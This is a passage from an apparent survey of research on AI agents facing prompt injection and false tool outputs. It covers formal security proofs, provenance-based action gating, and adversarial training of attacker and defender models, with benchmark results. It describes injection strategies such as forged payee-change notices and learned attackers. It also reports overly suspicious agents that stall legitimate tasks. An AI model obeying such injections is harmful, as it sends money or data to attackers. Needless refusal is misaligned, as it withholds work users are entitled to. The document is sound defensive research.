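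These costs also determine how much an agent loses by ignoring its inbox. The agent should pay a new account only if its belief exceeds 100/105 = 0.952, and one email from an honest inbox raises it only to 0.83, so the email is useful only as a reason to check. An agent that ignores its inbox and always pays the old account loses 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 per invoice on average. An agent that checks whenever it finds a notice loses 0.20 if ε = 0.1 and 0.06 if it knows that the inbox is honest. Ignoring the inbox therefore loses 0.05 more per invoice than checking in the first case and 0.19 more in the second. The possibility of corruption removes most of the value of genuine notices before the company adopts any defence.

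A policy that lets an email trigger a check but never choose the account does not quite meet the condition at the start of this section, because the payment can still depend on whether an email prompted the check. The attacker gains very little from this, since a forged notice can waste the agent's time but cannot direct the money to the attacker.

### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Experiments can show that particular attacks fail, but not that all attacks fail. Dongol therefore wrote definitions of security for agents and checked proofs about them with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

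The proofs apply to agents that fix a plan from the user's request before they read any untrusted content. A trusted program carries out the plan, a language model handles steps such as summarising an email, and a monitor allows or denies each tool call. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model reads untrusted content as data and never obeys instructions in it.

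Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, deals with leaks. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is one that the reference has too. The main result is the fence theorem. A fence withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, at the moment of the first untrusted read, and never gives those tools back. With such a fence, every plan is relatively secure under these conditions:

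- Each injected instruction that the model obeys produces a single tool call.
- The times at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance, which cannot depend on the user's secrets.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing.

The basic theorem covers runs that end, and an extra condition extends it to runs that may not. What the fence protects depends on when the agent raises it. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before raising the fence, an injected call can send the secret out first. If the agent raises the fence after reading the email but before reading the secret, it is still too late to protect anything private already in memory.

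A fence can also stop the agent from doing its job. If the fence withdraws the ability to send messages, the agent can't reply to an email it has read. A fence around payments would prevent the payment agent from paying any invoice it had read. The definition does not measure these losses, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same abilities. Dongol notes that a monitor that denied every call would count as secure.

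Approvals are more flexible, but they need to be specific. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the agent's next message without fixing its contents. An injected instruction can then make the agent send private data under that approval. If the user approves the exact message, the monitor rejects any other. The payment agent's employee should likewise approve an account and an amount, not just "the next payment".

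The companion paper extends the comparison from what an agent reveals to what it does. Let T(τ) be the trusted inputs in a run τ, and let TE(τ) be those inputs together with the agent's effects, such as payments, in the order they occur. Suppose two runs of the agent satisfy:

T(τ₁) = T(τ₂), but TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂)

Something other than the trusted inputs, usually the attacker's text, has changed what the agent did. "Relative integrity" then requires the reference to be able to produce both sequences from corresponding starting points. It may read different untrusted content to do so. Dongol illustrates the definition with an agent that has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email and obeys whatever the invoice contains:

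| Invoice | Agent's behaviour | Can the reference do this? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | Makes one payment | Yes | Accept |
| Instruction to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if the invoice names Mallory as payee | Accept |
| Instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Makes two payments | No | Reject |
| Instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards | Deletes the email | No | Reject |

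The second verdict follows from the purpose of the definition. The attacker could have put Mallory's name in the payee field without any injection, so obeying the instruction gives the attacker no new power. Dongol attributes the weakness to the plan, which is to pay whoever the invoice names.

A third property, relative robustness, covers cases that the other two miss because they test leaks and actions separately. An agent might leak a secret and perform an action in the same run, while the reference can do each only in separate runs. For example, a support desk might use a model to check customers' credentials. An injection that makes the model accept any customer passes both separate tests but fails the combined one.

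The proofs do not cover the ordinary agent loop, in which the language model chooses every call, because such an agent has no fixed plan and so no reference. The payment agent would need a redesign before any of these theorems applied to it. The proofs also do not cover bugs in the plan, or tools whose replies an attacker can choose after seeing the query.

In a "dual-LLM" design, the planner never sees untrusted text, and a second model answers questions about it. An injection can still change an answer, such as the supplier's account number, without making an extra call. The fence theorem assumes that injections act through calls, so it does not cover this case, which Dongol models separately. A forged notice that contains no instruction is a deeper problem, because the reference agent reads the same notice as data and gives the same wrong answer, so the comparison does not reveal the error.

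### Stopping a false belief before it causes harm

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of 104 papers on agent security, divides an attack into four stages. The agent forms a false belief, the belief leads to an intention, the system permits the action, and the action does harm. A defence can stop the attack at any stage. Isolation in *AgentSys* mainly protects beliefs, AttriGuard tests the link between untrusted text and intentions, and the two kinds of gate control which actions the system permits.

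Their own proposal makes permission depend on the beliefs behind an action. Each belief has a label that records its source, integrity, age and the path by which it reached the agent. Each intention lists the beliefs that justify it. The system then rates its trust in a belief:

trust = high if the strength of the evidence is at least θ and the source is verified or attested; otherwise low

It refuses any high-risk action if the plan immediately before it relies on a low-trust belief.

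In the invoice example, the forged notice raises the agent's belief in a new account to 0.32, and this belief is labelled "email, unverified". The agent may still intend to pay that account, but the system refuses because a payment is high-risk and the belief has low trust. The system allows a check because it is low-risk. If the check reports a change, the belief rises to 0.98 and has a verified source. It then exceeds the θ of 0.952 suggested by the costs above. Shi and colleagues require human review for high-risk actions based on trusted beliefs, so a person would still have to approve the payment.

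This rule also protects an overconfident agent, because confidence can't substitute for a verified source. The agent keeps its false belief but can't act on it without a check.

Shi and colleagues state as a theorem that no high-risk action can follow from a plan that relies on a low-trust belief. This nearly restates the permission rule. The difficult part is ensuring that the labels and justifications are accurate. If the language model writes its own list of reasons, it might cite the employee's request and omit the email. A compromised model can invent a harmless explanation, so He and colleagues refuse to rely on an agent's explanations. The surrounding program should record what influenced each decision, as it does in *Context-to-Execution Integrity*. The labels must also stay attached to beliefs that the agent saves to memory.

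Even accurate labels would not protect against missing information. If an attacker deletes a genuine notice, the agent still has an outdated account number from the company's own records. The payment relies only on trusted beliefs, so the system permits it. With these costs, the company loses 5 instead of 100.

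## Training an agent against corrupted observations

The gates and checks described so far are programs that surround the language model and leave it unchanged. Training changes the model's policy by rewarding good results in episodes with corrupted observations. The training's designer has to decide where the corruption comes from.

The designer can fix a distribution D of corruptions in advance and look for the policy with the best average result:

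max over π of E[return | π, ν], with ν drawn from D

Alternatively, an attacker can learn alongside the agent, so that the agent always practises against something that currently works. This aims at the worst-case value defined earlier:

max over π of min over ν in N of E[return | π, ν]

Averaging over D suits accidental faults, because a server's failures do not depend on the agent's policy. An attacker, however, can choose a ν that D almost never produces. Training against the worst case in N covers such a choice in principle, but no training procedure can search all of N.

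### Practising on random faults

*AgentRobustBench* uses a fixed distribution of ordinary faults, with no attacker. Its POMDP has the same basic parts as the earlier ones. The benchmark classifies 22 types of fault by the part of the POMDP they disturb, and applies them to 199 short tool-use tasks to make 3,522 test cases. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls under each class of fault, first across the 21 models tested and then for one small model after three kinds of training.

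| Class | What changes | Loss, most models | Clean training | Half perturbed | All perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors, reworded requests and descriptions | Under 5 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Action | An extra tool with the same name or a similar function | 10–20 | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Reward | Misleading tool names, costs or response times | About 40 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
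| Transition | The first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

The faults in the first row are meant to leave the meaning intact, so the small losses there do not show that models handle false observations well. The "reward" faults, which do the most damage, change what the agent reads about its tools but not the scoring rule, so they are also false observations under the definitions used here.

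The training recipe adapts domain randomisation from robotics, where engineers vary friction, lighting and other simulated conditions so that the real world is likely to fall within the range the robot has practised. It uses ToolRL, a public recipe that trains the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples, and changes only the examples. One version perturbs all of them, drawing evenly on the 16 types of fault in the first three classes, and another perturbs about half. Neither includes runtime errors, because a fixed example cannot contain a tool's reply to a call the model has not yet made.

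Accuracy on clean tasks hardly changed, but accuracy on perturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3% when every training example was perturbed and to 46.1% when half were. *AgentRobustBench* describes a dose response, in which more perturbation in training gives smaller losses, but only the "reward" row clearly supports this. The differences in the "observation" row are well within the margin of error.

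The improvement on runtime errors is more surprising because the model was never trained on them. Failures fell from 808 to 702. Cases where the model gave up without a second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so the model had apparently learned to keep trying. The scorer gives full credit for repeating the right call even after an access-denied error, though outside a benchmark such an error can be a good reason to stop.

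Another test measured how well training transfers to faults missing from D. Training on only "observation" and "action" faults raised accuracy on "reward" faults from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size included "reward" faults, accuracy on them reached 30.3%. Training on the other faults thus gave a little over a third of the improvement, and an attacker can choose faults that the designer left out.

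### A game against a learning attacker

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker too, alongside the defender, which is the tool-using agent. It models the training as a partially observable Markov game, which extends a POMDP to two players with separate observations and rewards. The attacker can write only once at each of a set of fixed places in the tool results, but an episode may contain several of them, so the attacker can revise its text after the defender responds.

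The state contains the condition of the tools, both players' histories, the places already used, whose turn it is and how many steps remain. Each player sees only part of it:

- **The defender** sees its instructions, the user's request, its own messages and tool calls, and the tool results with any injected text.
- **The attacker** sees its goal, usually down to the tool call it has to bring about, along with the text around the injection point, its earlier attempts and an excerpt of the defender's visible actions. It also learns whether its goal is still unmet. It does not see the defender's system prompt or private reasoning.

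Both histories reset after each episode, so the game leaves out attacks through long-term memory.

Rewards arrive only at the end. The attacker gets 1 if the attack succeeds, 0.05 if it fails but every injection had a valid format, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing to finish but resisting the attack, and −1 if the attack succeeds, even if it also finishes the task. The defender's expected reward is therefore:

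E[R_D] = 1.2 × P(safe completion) − 0.8 × P(attack succeeds) − 0.2

An agent that does nothing earns −0.2, so refusing every task is not a good policy. Under these weights, a successful attack is less than twice as bad as an unfinished task. Relative to safe completion, an attack reduces the reward by 2 and an unfinished task reduces it by 1.2. In the earlier invoice example, paying an attacker was 20 times as bad as paying an outdated account, so a payment agent trained on CoER's rewards might take too many risks.

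The game is not zero-sum, unlike the state-adversarial models discussed earlier, in which the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. When an injection fails, the attacker gets the same reward whether or not the agent completes the user's task, so it has no incentive to learn attacks that only disrupt the task.

Both players start from the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, and training has three stages:

1. The attacker learns by imitation from 3,995 successful attacks written by stronger models.
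2. Both players learn at the same time by reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the training configurations contain an attack. Of these, 40% pair the two current players, 50% pair a current player with an older version of its opponent, and 10% use fixed attack templates. The older opponents are there so that the defender does not forget how to resist earlier attacks.
3. Saved attackers target two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The defender then imitates 5,760 episodes in which those models finished the task safely.

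Zhang and colleagues tested the result on 1,187 cases with an attacker that adapts within each episode.

| Training | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks finished safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Game, current opponents only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Game, current and past opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
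| Game followed by imitation | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

The game was barely better than training on templates against fixed attacks, and about five points better against adaptive ones. Imitation accounts for most of the remaining improvement, but it relied on the learned attackers to produce the episodes to imitate. With the same teachers and amount of data, imitation that started from an untrained defender and used fixed attacks resulted in a 15.0% attack success rate. Using the learned attackers reduced this to 6.0%, and also starting from the game-trained defender reduced it to 0.25%.

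The adaptive attacker in these tests was a product of CoER's training. AgentLAB, an outside benchmark whose attacks GPT-5.4 wrote and adapted, better tests how the agent handles unfamiliar attacks. Attack success there fell from 37.4% to 15.8% after the game, then only to 14.1% after imitation, although safe completion rose from 70.4% to 77.1%. Imitation had almost eliminated the familiar attacker's successes, so much of the protection behind the 0.2% figure is probably specific to attackers like those in training.

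### Varied attacks and self-imitation

Training against a more successful attacker can leave an agent more vulnerable to new attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing systems that learn to write injections. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found a working attack for 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer for 33.39%. But the strongest of three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

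The defender trained on PISmith's data was also weaker in two of the other three comparisons. But there were only 40 test tasks, so those gaps are just one and two tasks, and most of the evidence for the pattern comes from the first result.

The proposed explanation is that such attackers find one trick and reword it. PIPETTE therefore has a language model describe how each successful injection works, and builds a dictionary of the underlying strategies. A new attack earns an extra reward:

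r = success × (1 − how fully the dictionary explains the attack)

Success is scored as 0 or 1, so a novel attack that fails receives no extra reward. Training on the resulting collection of attacks gave the lowest attack success rate in all four comparisons, between 2.5% and 20.0%. The collections also differed in size, so variety may not be the only cause of the lower rates.

PIPETTE then trains the defender to check, before each action, whether the last observation contains an instruction and whether the planned call serves the user's request. It also scores individual tokens. During training the designer knows which text is the attack, so the program can compare how likely the model would be to write each token after a note to ignore that text and after a note to obey it:

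score = ln [P(token | note to ignore) / P(token | note to obey)]

This penalises the parts of a reply that follow from the injection more than the rest of the episode. On Qwen3-4B, adding the token scores raised completion of ordinary tasks from 60.8% to 64.95%. The original model completed 61.9%.

Dhouib and colleagues avoid a learning attacker altogether. In their method, RAISED, a frozen copy of the model invents tool-use tasks, solves them and writes injections for the tool results. The trainable copy then has to reproduce the frozen copy's behaviour on the clean version, whether or not its own version contains an injection:

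loss = average over episodes of Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ p(· | h′ᵢ))

Here qᵢ is the frozen model's next-token distribution given the clean history, and p(· | h′ᵢ) is the trainable model's next-token distribution given a history that may be clean or injected. Many of the invented tasks require the agent to follow legitimate guidance in a tool result, so ignoring all such guidance would raise the loss.

Neither paper tests the other's method, and they use different models and attacks. Both report results on AgentDojo, shown here before and after training.

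| Method | Model | Prewritten attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPETTE | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 17.5% → 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| PIPETTE | Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| PIPETTE | GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 92.5% → 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |
| RAISED | Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% → 1.0% | Not tested | 84.5% → 83.5% |
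| RAISED | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7% → 0.5% | Not tested | 48.5% → 50.2% |

The adaptive column gives results from the stronger of two automated attack searches, each with about 250 attempts per task. Both methods lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about a percentage point at most. The evidence of robustness is stronger for PIPETTE because it was tested against attacks that adapted to the trained agent. However, during the stronger search, Qwen3.6-27B completed fewer of the users' tasks after PIPETTE training (90.0%) than before it (97.5%). RAISED increased Gemma's completion of users' tasks under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%, but those attacks were prewritten.

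### No equilibrium and no bound

A game is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. None of these procedures shows that it has reached an equilibrium. CoER trains against a few versions of one attacker, and PIPETTE collects attacks on the original model once, then trains the defender without collecting new attacks on the updated model.

Nor do the tests bound the worst case. For any attacker ν̂ in N that a tester happens to find:

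min over ν in N of E[return | π, ν] ≤ E[return | π, ν̂]

A successful attack proves that the defender has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a better attacker. Against CoER's final defender, a single attempt succeeded in 0.25% of cases. When eight attempts were made, two from each of four saved attackers, at least one succeeded in 4.97% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues also froze the defender and continued training an attacker against it. Success peaked at 0.59% of the eligible episodes in which the attacker got to act. This is the right kind of test, but an attacker that learns from success learns little when nearly every attempt fails, and He and colleagues expect that a second round of PIPETTE would face the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker could miss weaknesses because it shares the defender's base model. An attacker built on a different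 model might start with better attacks.

### Training at the wrong corruption rate

Training on many attacks can also make an agent too suspicious. Suppose the payment agent trains in a simulation where an attacker controls half of all inboxes, and then works for a company where an attacker controls 1% of them. As before, the attacker always writes that the supplier's account has changed.

| | Training, ε = 0.5 | Deployment, ε = 0.01 |
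|---|---|---|
| Probability of the email if changed | 0.975 | 0.951 |
| Probability of the email if not changed | 0.505 | 0.020 |
| Correct belief in a change after the email | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Best action | Pay the old account | Check |

The last row uses the earlier costs of 100 for paying a false account, 5 for paying an outdated one and 0.5 for a check. Although the agent receives no value of ε, successful training teaches it to act as if ε were 0.5, because that policy has the highest average return in training.

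In deployment, the agent therefore ignores true messages. Of 1,000 invoices, about 50 will come from suppliers that have changed accounts, and about 47 of those suppliers will have sent a genuine notice. The agent always pays the old account, losing an average of 0.25 per invoice. Checking after each notice would reduce the average loss to about 0.08.

The usual measurements would not reveal the problem. The agent never pays an attacker, so its attack success rate is zero, and it pays 95% of all invoices correctly because most suppliers have not moved. But it is always wrong on invoices with a genuine notice of a move, where an agent that checked would be right 95% of the time.

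High corruption rates are common in training. An attack was present in three-quarters of CoER's training configurations, and a fault was present in about half of the examples in one of *AgentRobustBench*'s two recipes and all of the examples in the other. The training rate matters mainly when forged and genuine messages look alike. If no honest email contained a particular kind of order, for example, an agent could reject such orders at any value of ε without losing a genuine message.

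RAISED would have the same difficulty with a perfect forgery. Suppose the same notice appears in training both in a clean task and as an injection. The frozen model pays the new account in the clean task, but the target for the injected version is to pay the old one. Because the inputs are identical, the loss is smallest when the trained model's probabilities are the average of the two targets. If half of such notices in training were injections, the agent would pay the new account half the time, whatever the rate of injections in deployment.

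Reweighting can correct a known mismatch between the attack rates in training and deployment. In the invoice simulation, half the episodes are corrupted, compared with 1% in deployment. Multiplying the return from each honest episode by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and from each corrupted one by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 makes the average return match deployment, while the agent still trains on many attacks. But the company would need to estimate the real attack rate, which could rise if attackers became more active.

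Excessive suspicion can be measured by an agent's success on uncorrupted tasks whose correct action depends on outside content. The AgentDyn benchmark comes close to measuring this, because its tasks can require the agent to follow legitimate third-party instructions. Dhouib and colleagues used it to compare RAISED with SecAlign++, a related version of the training used for the SecAlign model in the earlier email tests. On Gemma, SecAlign++ reduced completion of clean AgentDyn tasks from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED reduced it only to 60.0%. In one example of excessive suspicion, a defended agent had permission to change a password and could retrieve the verification code with its tools, but stopped and asked the user for the code.

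SecAlign++ did not show this loss on five more general tests of tool use. It scored higher than the original Gemma on four and one point lower on the fifth. It is still unclear whether PIPETTE causes the loss, because it used AgentDyn for training and reported ordinary task completion on AgentDojo.

For the payment agent, the test would consist of invoices with genuine notices of a new account, each paired with a forged version.

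## Testing the model against agents' behaviour

The decision process provides the standard of correct behaviour that this kind of test needs. An agent that updates its belief correctly and knows how reliable its sources are should behave in three ways, which an experimenter can check without inspecting the agent's internals.

### Three predictions

**Discounting.** The less reliable a source is, the less its reports should change the agent's belief, so the same words should have different effects depending on where they came from. In the invoice example, an emailed notice multiplies the odds of a new account by 95 if the inbox is uncorrupted and by 8.8 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 the factor is 1, so the email leaves the odds unchanged.

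Conflicting sources tend to leave the agent's belief in the middle range, where more evidence could change its decision. As in the earlier example, the agent should check further whenever the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the penalty for checking, and then act on what it finds.

**No harm from feedback.** On average, an agent that receives a free observation should do at least as well as it would without one. Let b be the belief before the observation and bₒ the belief after observation o. Without the observation, the agent's best expected reward is:

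maxₐ Σₛ b(s) × R(s, a)

With the observation, it is:

Σₒ Pr(o) × maxₐ Σₛ bₒ(s) × R(s, a)

Weighted by the probability of each observation, the updated beliefs average to the original belief: Σₒ Pr(o) × bₒ(s) = b(s). An agent that takes the same action after every observation therefore gets the same expected reward as it would without observing anything. Choosing the best action for each observation never lowers this reward and may raise it.

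The argument fails if the agent misjudges the source, because it then picks the best action for a wrong belief, which may be worse than the action it would have taken with no observation. For example, suppose that any wrong payment costs 1, no check is available, and the attacker always sends a notice naming the attacker's own account. The table gives the average loss per invoice.

| Corruption rate | Agent ignores the inbox | Agent assumes the inbox is honest | Agent knows ε |
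|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0.050 |

The trusting agent benefits from its inbox until ε reaches about 0.04, and beyond that it would be better off without one. The agent that knows ε stops following notices once they do more harm than good.

The prediction applies only on average. At ε = 0.01, even the well-informed agent pays the attacker whenever there is one, because 99% of inboxes are honest. An experiment that makes every observation false can therefore produce terrible results without refuting the prediction, unless the agent could have recognised that the observations were false.

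### Discounting unreliable sources

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tests discounting by changing only the stated source of a claim. In each of its 450 tasks, a model must choose its next tool call, and the prompt already contains enough evidence to identify the right one. The experimenters add a statement labelled either as a trusted current record or as untrusted external text. The prompt also includes a policy listing the sources that can determine each decision.

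A statement that competed with the right action lowered the model's log-odds score for that action by 2.08 when marked as trusted and by 1.10 when marked as untrusted. Marking the statement as untrusted therefore removed almost half of its effect, but under the policy it should have removed all of it.

Across five open models, changing the marker from trusted to untrusted changed the action in only 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. The change corrected a wrong action in 4.0% of the competing cases and made a correct action wrong in 1.2%, so the discount helped more often than it hurt.

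The low rates partly reflect how much good evidence the prompts contained. In a separate test, the experimenters removed one piece of valid evidence and compared the agent's action with and without the competing unauthorised text. The two actions differed in 24.6% of comparisons. In one baggage task, the user had authorised two bags, but memory held an old preference for four. Qwen3-4B chose two with the full context, four without the authorisation, and two again without either the authorisation or the old preference. This exact pattern, in which only the unauthorised text produces the error, occurred in 2.4% of comparisons.

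The audit varies a source's authority, which is not quite the same as its reliability. An outside note can be accurate even if its writer has no authority to decide who receives a payment. The discounting prediction is about accuracy, so labels showing how often a source is right would test it more directly.

Yang and colleagues added such labels to false search results. The agents wrote their own queries, and a program edited the results to give a plausible wrong answer, such as naming a former German chancellor instead of the current one. The prompt told the agents to take the labels into account. The table gives the share of false answers that six models adopted.

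| Reliability label | False answers adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| High | 74.9% |
| Low | 70.3% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |

On questions where the agents received the false answer under both labels, the gap between "high" and "low" was 4.4 percentage points. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a clear effect on average.

These six models could answer about 53% of the questions without searching. If they had relied on a poor source only for the questions they could not answer, they would have adopted roughly 47% of the false answers, well below the actual 71.5%. The program edited every relevant result so that they all agreed, which partly excuses the models. But an agent persuaded by that agreement makes the same mistake as one that counts two emails from a hijacked inbox as separate evidence.

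Agents did respond to how plausible an answer was. The 14 models in the main test adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers but only 12.6% of answers borrowed from unrelated questions, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. Even 12.6% is hard to reconcile with correct updating, since "11" is an unlikely name however trustworthy the source.

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge claims using ten retrieved passages, and varied how many of the passages were false. The models' verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time with no false passages, 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. These rates exclude cases where the model declined to give a verdict.

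The style of the false passages also mattered. Agents gave wrong verdicts 36.9% of the time when the passages read like rumours, 42.4% when they were formal and full of citations, and 54.8% when they read like neutral news reports. Discounting rumours makes sense, but attackers can easily imitate a more trusted style, so style should soon stop being useful evidence of reliability.

Replacing phrases such as "results prove" with more cautious ones such as "results suggest" raised agents' error rate on true claims from 6.8% to 14.5%. If agents treated cautious wording as a sign of weak evidence, it should also have helped them reject false claims, but their error rate on those claims fell only from 45.7% to 43.1%. The percentages imply about 15 true and 15 false claims per model, so the difference between the two effects is uncertain.

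### Checking conflicting evidence

Agents often fail to check a result even when checking is easy. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems, with tools for the calculations. In the corrupted runs, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one, such as only one of the two roots of a quadratic equation.

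The comparison covered four policies. One had no special verification step, and another required the agent to reconsider its work before submitting an answer. The other two offered optional help, one from a fresh copy of the model that had not seen the agent's reasoning and the other from a tool that checked the result by a different method.

| Policy | Haiku 4.5, correct | Sonnet 5, correct | Runs with any check |
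|---|---|---|---|
| No verification step | 72.4% | 81.5% | Not reported |
| Required reconsideration | 100% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 68.5% |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% | 74.5% |

The first two columns cover corrupted runs only. Without corruption, both models solved every graded problem under the first two policies. The last column combines the two models and counts any check, including repeating a calculation. Agents used the optional reviewer in only 7 of 54 runs and the other checking tool in 19 of 55.

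With the optional reviewer available, agents that checked in any way got all 37 answers right, while those that did not check got 6 of 17 right. If agents had checked as often as they did under the required policy, with the same success rates, their overall accuracy would have been about 94% instead of 80%. That estimate is probably too high, because agents may have checked mainly when the error was easy to see.

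The perfect score for required reconsideration should also be read with caution. The tool never returned more than one false result in a run, so an agent could get the right answer by simply repeating the call, as happened in 11 of the 55 runs. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and each model had fewer than 30 runs in each condition. The improvement was statistically significant for Haiku but not for Sonnet.

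A tool that is wrong in the same way every time is harder to check. The arithmetic tests by Yang and colleagues multiplied every number in the tool's output by a factor that was fixed for each problem. Most models made more tool calls when the results were false, which suggests that they noticed something wrong. But repeating a calculation returned the same false answer, so it was no more informative than searching a hijacked inbox a second time. A calculation with a known answer would be a better check. An agent that asked the tool to print 1 would have received the factor and could have divided the other results by it.

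Zhan and colleagues built a different trap that wastes an agent's effort. They added fake papers to a network of real academic citations, with links that led the agent in a loop. Following the first fake link is a reasonable mistake. After a full loop, though, the agent is rereading pages, so its belief should not change, and each further step uses up some of its ten allowed tool calls. GPT-4o entered the traps in 94.6% of runs, Qwen2.5-72B in 96.1%, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Llama-3-70B rarely followed any citations at all, so its rate of 5.6% is not evidence of resistance.

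Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and resisting these traps are independent abilities, and even that one often comes at the expense of the other. Their summary figures offer little support for this. Among the four models that used the tools properly, Claude did best on both tests and Qwen did worst on both, though four models are too few to settle the question.

It matters when an agent acts, as well as whether it checks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one version and stop or ask for clarification in the other. In one example, a file's metadata gives its version as 2024, while the official register gives 2025. An agent acting at random would get at most 25% of the pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

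Conflicting evidence is only one of the benchmark's eight scenarios, so these totals do not measure it alone. In one directly relevant type of failure, some agents cancelled a flight, then discovered that no suitable replacement existed, and only then reported the problem. Looking for a replacement first would have taken almost no effort. The payment agent would make the equivalent mistake if it phoned the supplier only after sending the money.

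### False feedback compared with no feedback

To test whether feedback can do harm, an experiment needs a condition with no feedback. Many studies lack one, including Wu and colleagues' paired runs on financial advice. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt, the available actions and the eight-step limit fixed, and changed only whether the tool returned true evidence, false evidence or no evidence.

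The tasks were HotpotQA, FEVER and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages. In FEVER, the agent judges whether evidence supports a claim. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems, which the agent solved with a calculator. HotpotQA scores measure how much the words of the agent's answer overlap with those of the right answer, from 0 to 100. The other scores are the percentage of answers that were correct.

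| Task | Model | True results | No results | False results | Break-even corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

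False results were worse than none in every row. The last column is a further calculation from these scores. It gives the share of sessions that would have to be corrupted before the tool did more harm than good on average:

break-even = (true − none) / (true − false)

For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the break-even point is (65.8 − 52.7) / (65.8 − 2.8) = 0.21. If fewer than 21% of sessions were corrupted, using the search tool would raise its average score. The stronger model has a lower break-even point on this task because searching raises its score less in clean sessions and lowers it more in corrupted ones.

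The experiment therefore does not refute the prediction for an agent that expects corruption to be rare. But some of the false results were easy to recognise. In the HotpotQA runs in the table, the search tool kept returning paragraphs from pages the agent had not asked for. A working search tool would rarely do that eight times in a row, so an agent that updated its beliefs correctly should soon have concluded that the tool was broken and answered from its own knowledge.

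The very low scores may also have causes other than false beliefs. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so it may often have kept searching until it had no step left for an answer. Llama's 3.1% on FEVER is far below the score expected from guessing randomly among so few possible verdicts, which also suggests that many runs ended without a usable verdict. The theorem assumes that observations use no resources, but an agent that spends its last step searching can no longer answer.

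Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their arithmetic tests by counting only answers that match a false value from the tool. The 14 models they tested solved 85.3% of the problems without a tool. When the tool returned a false value, the models gave that value as their answer 35.5% of the time, so they were right at most 64.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested more realistic errors. When searches returned only misleading pages on related topics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on HotpotQA, well below the 22.3 it scored with no results. When only the first page was misleading and later searches worked normally, it scored 39.1. In a separate test, however, corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the damage for the same model, which is hard to reconcile with that recovery.

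One filter ran each search twice and accepted the result only if the two versions were similar. It never accepted a corrupted result, but it helped less than this suggests because it also rejected many clean results. At corruption rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, it accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of results, which is close to the chance that both versions were clean (49%, 25% and 9%). It therefore rejected a larger share of the clean results as corruption increased.

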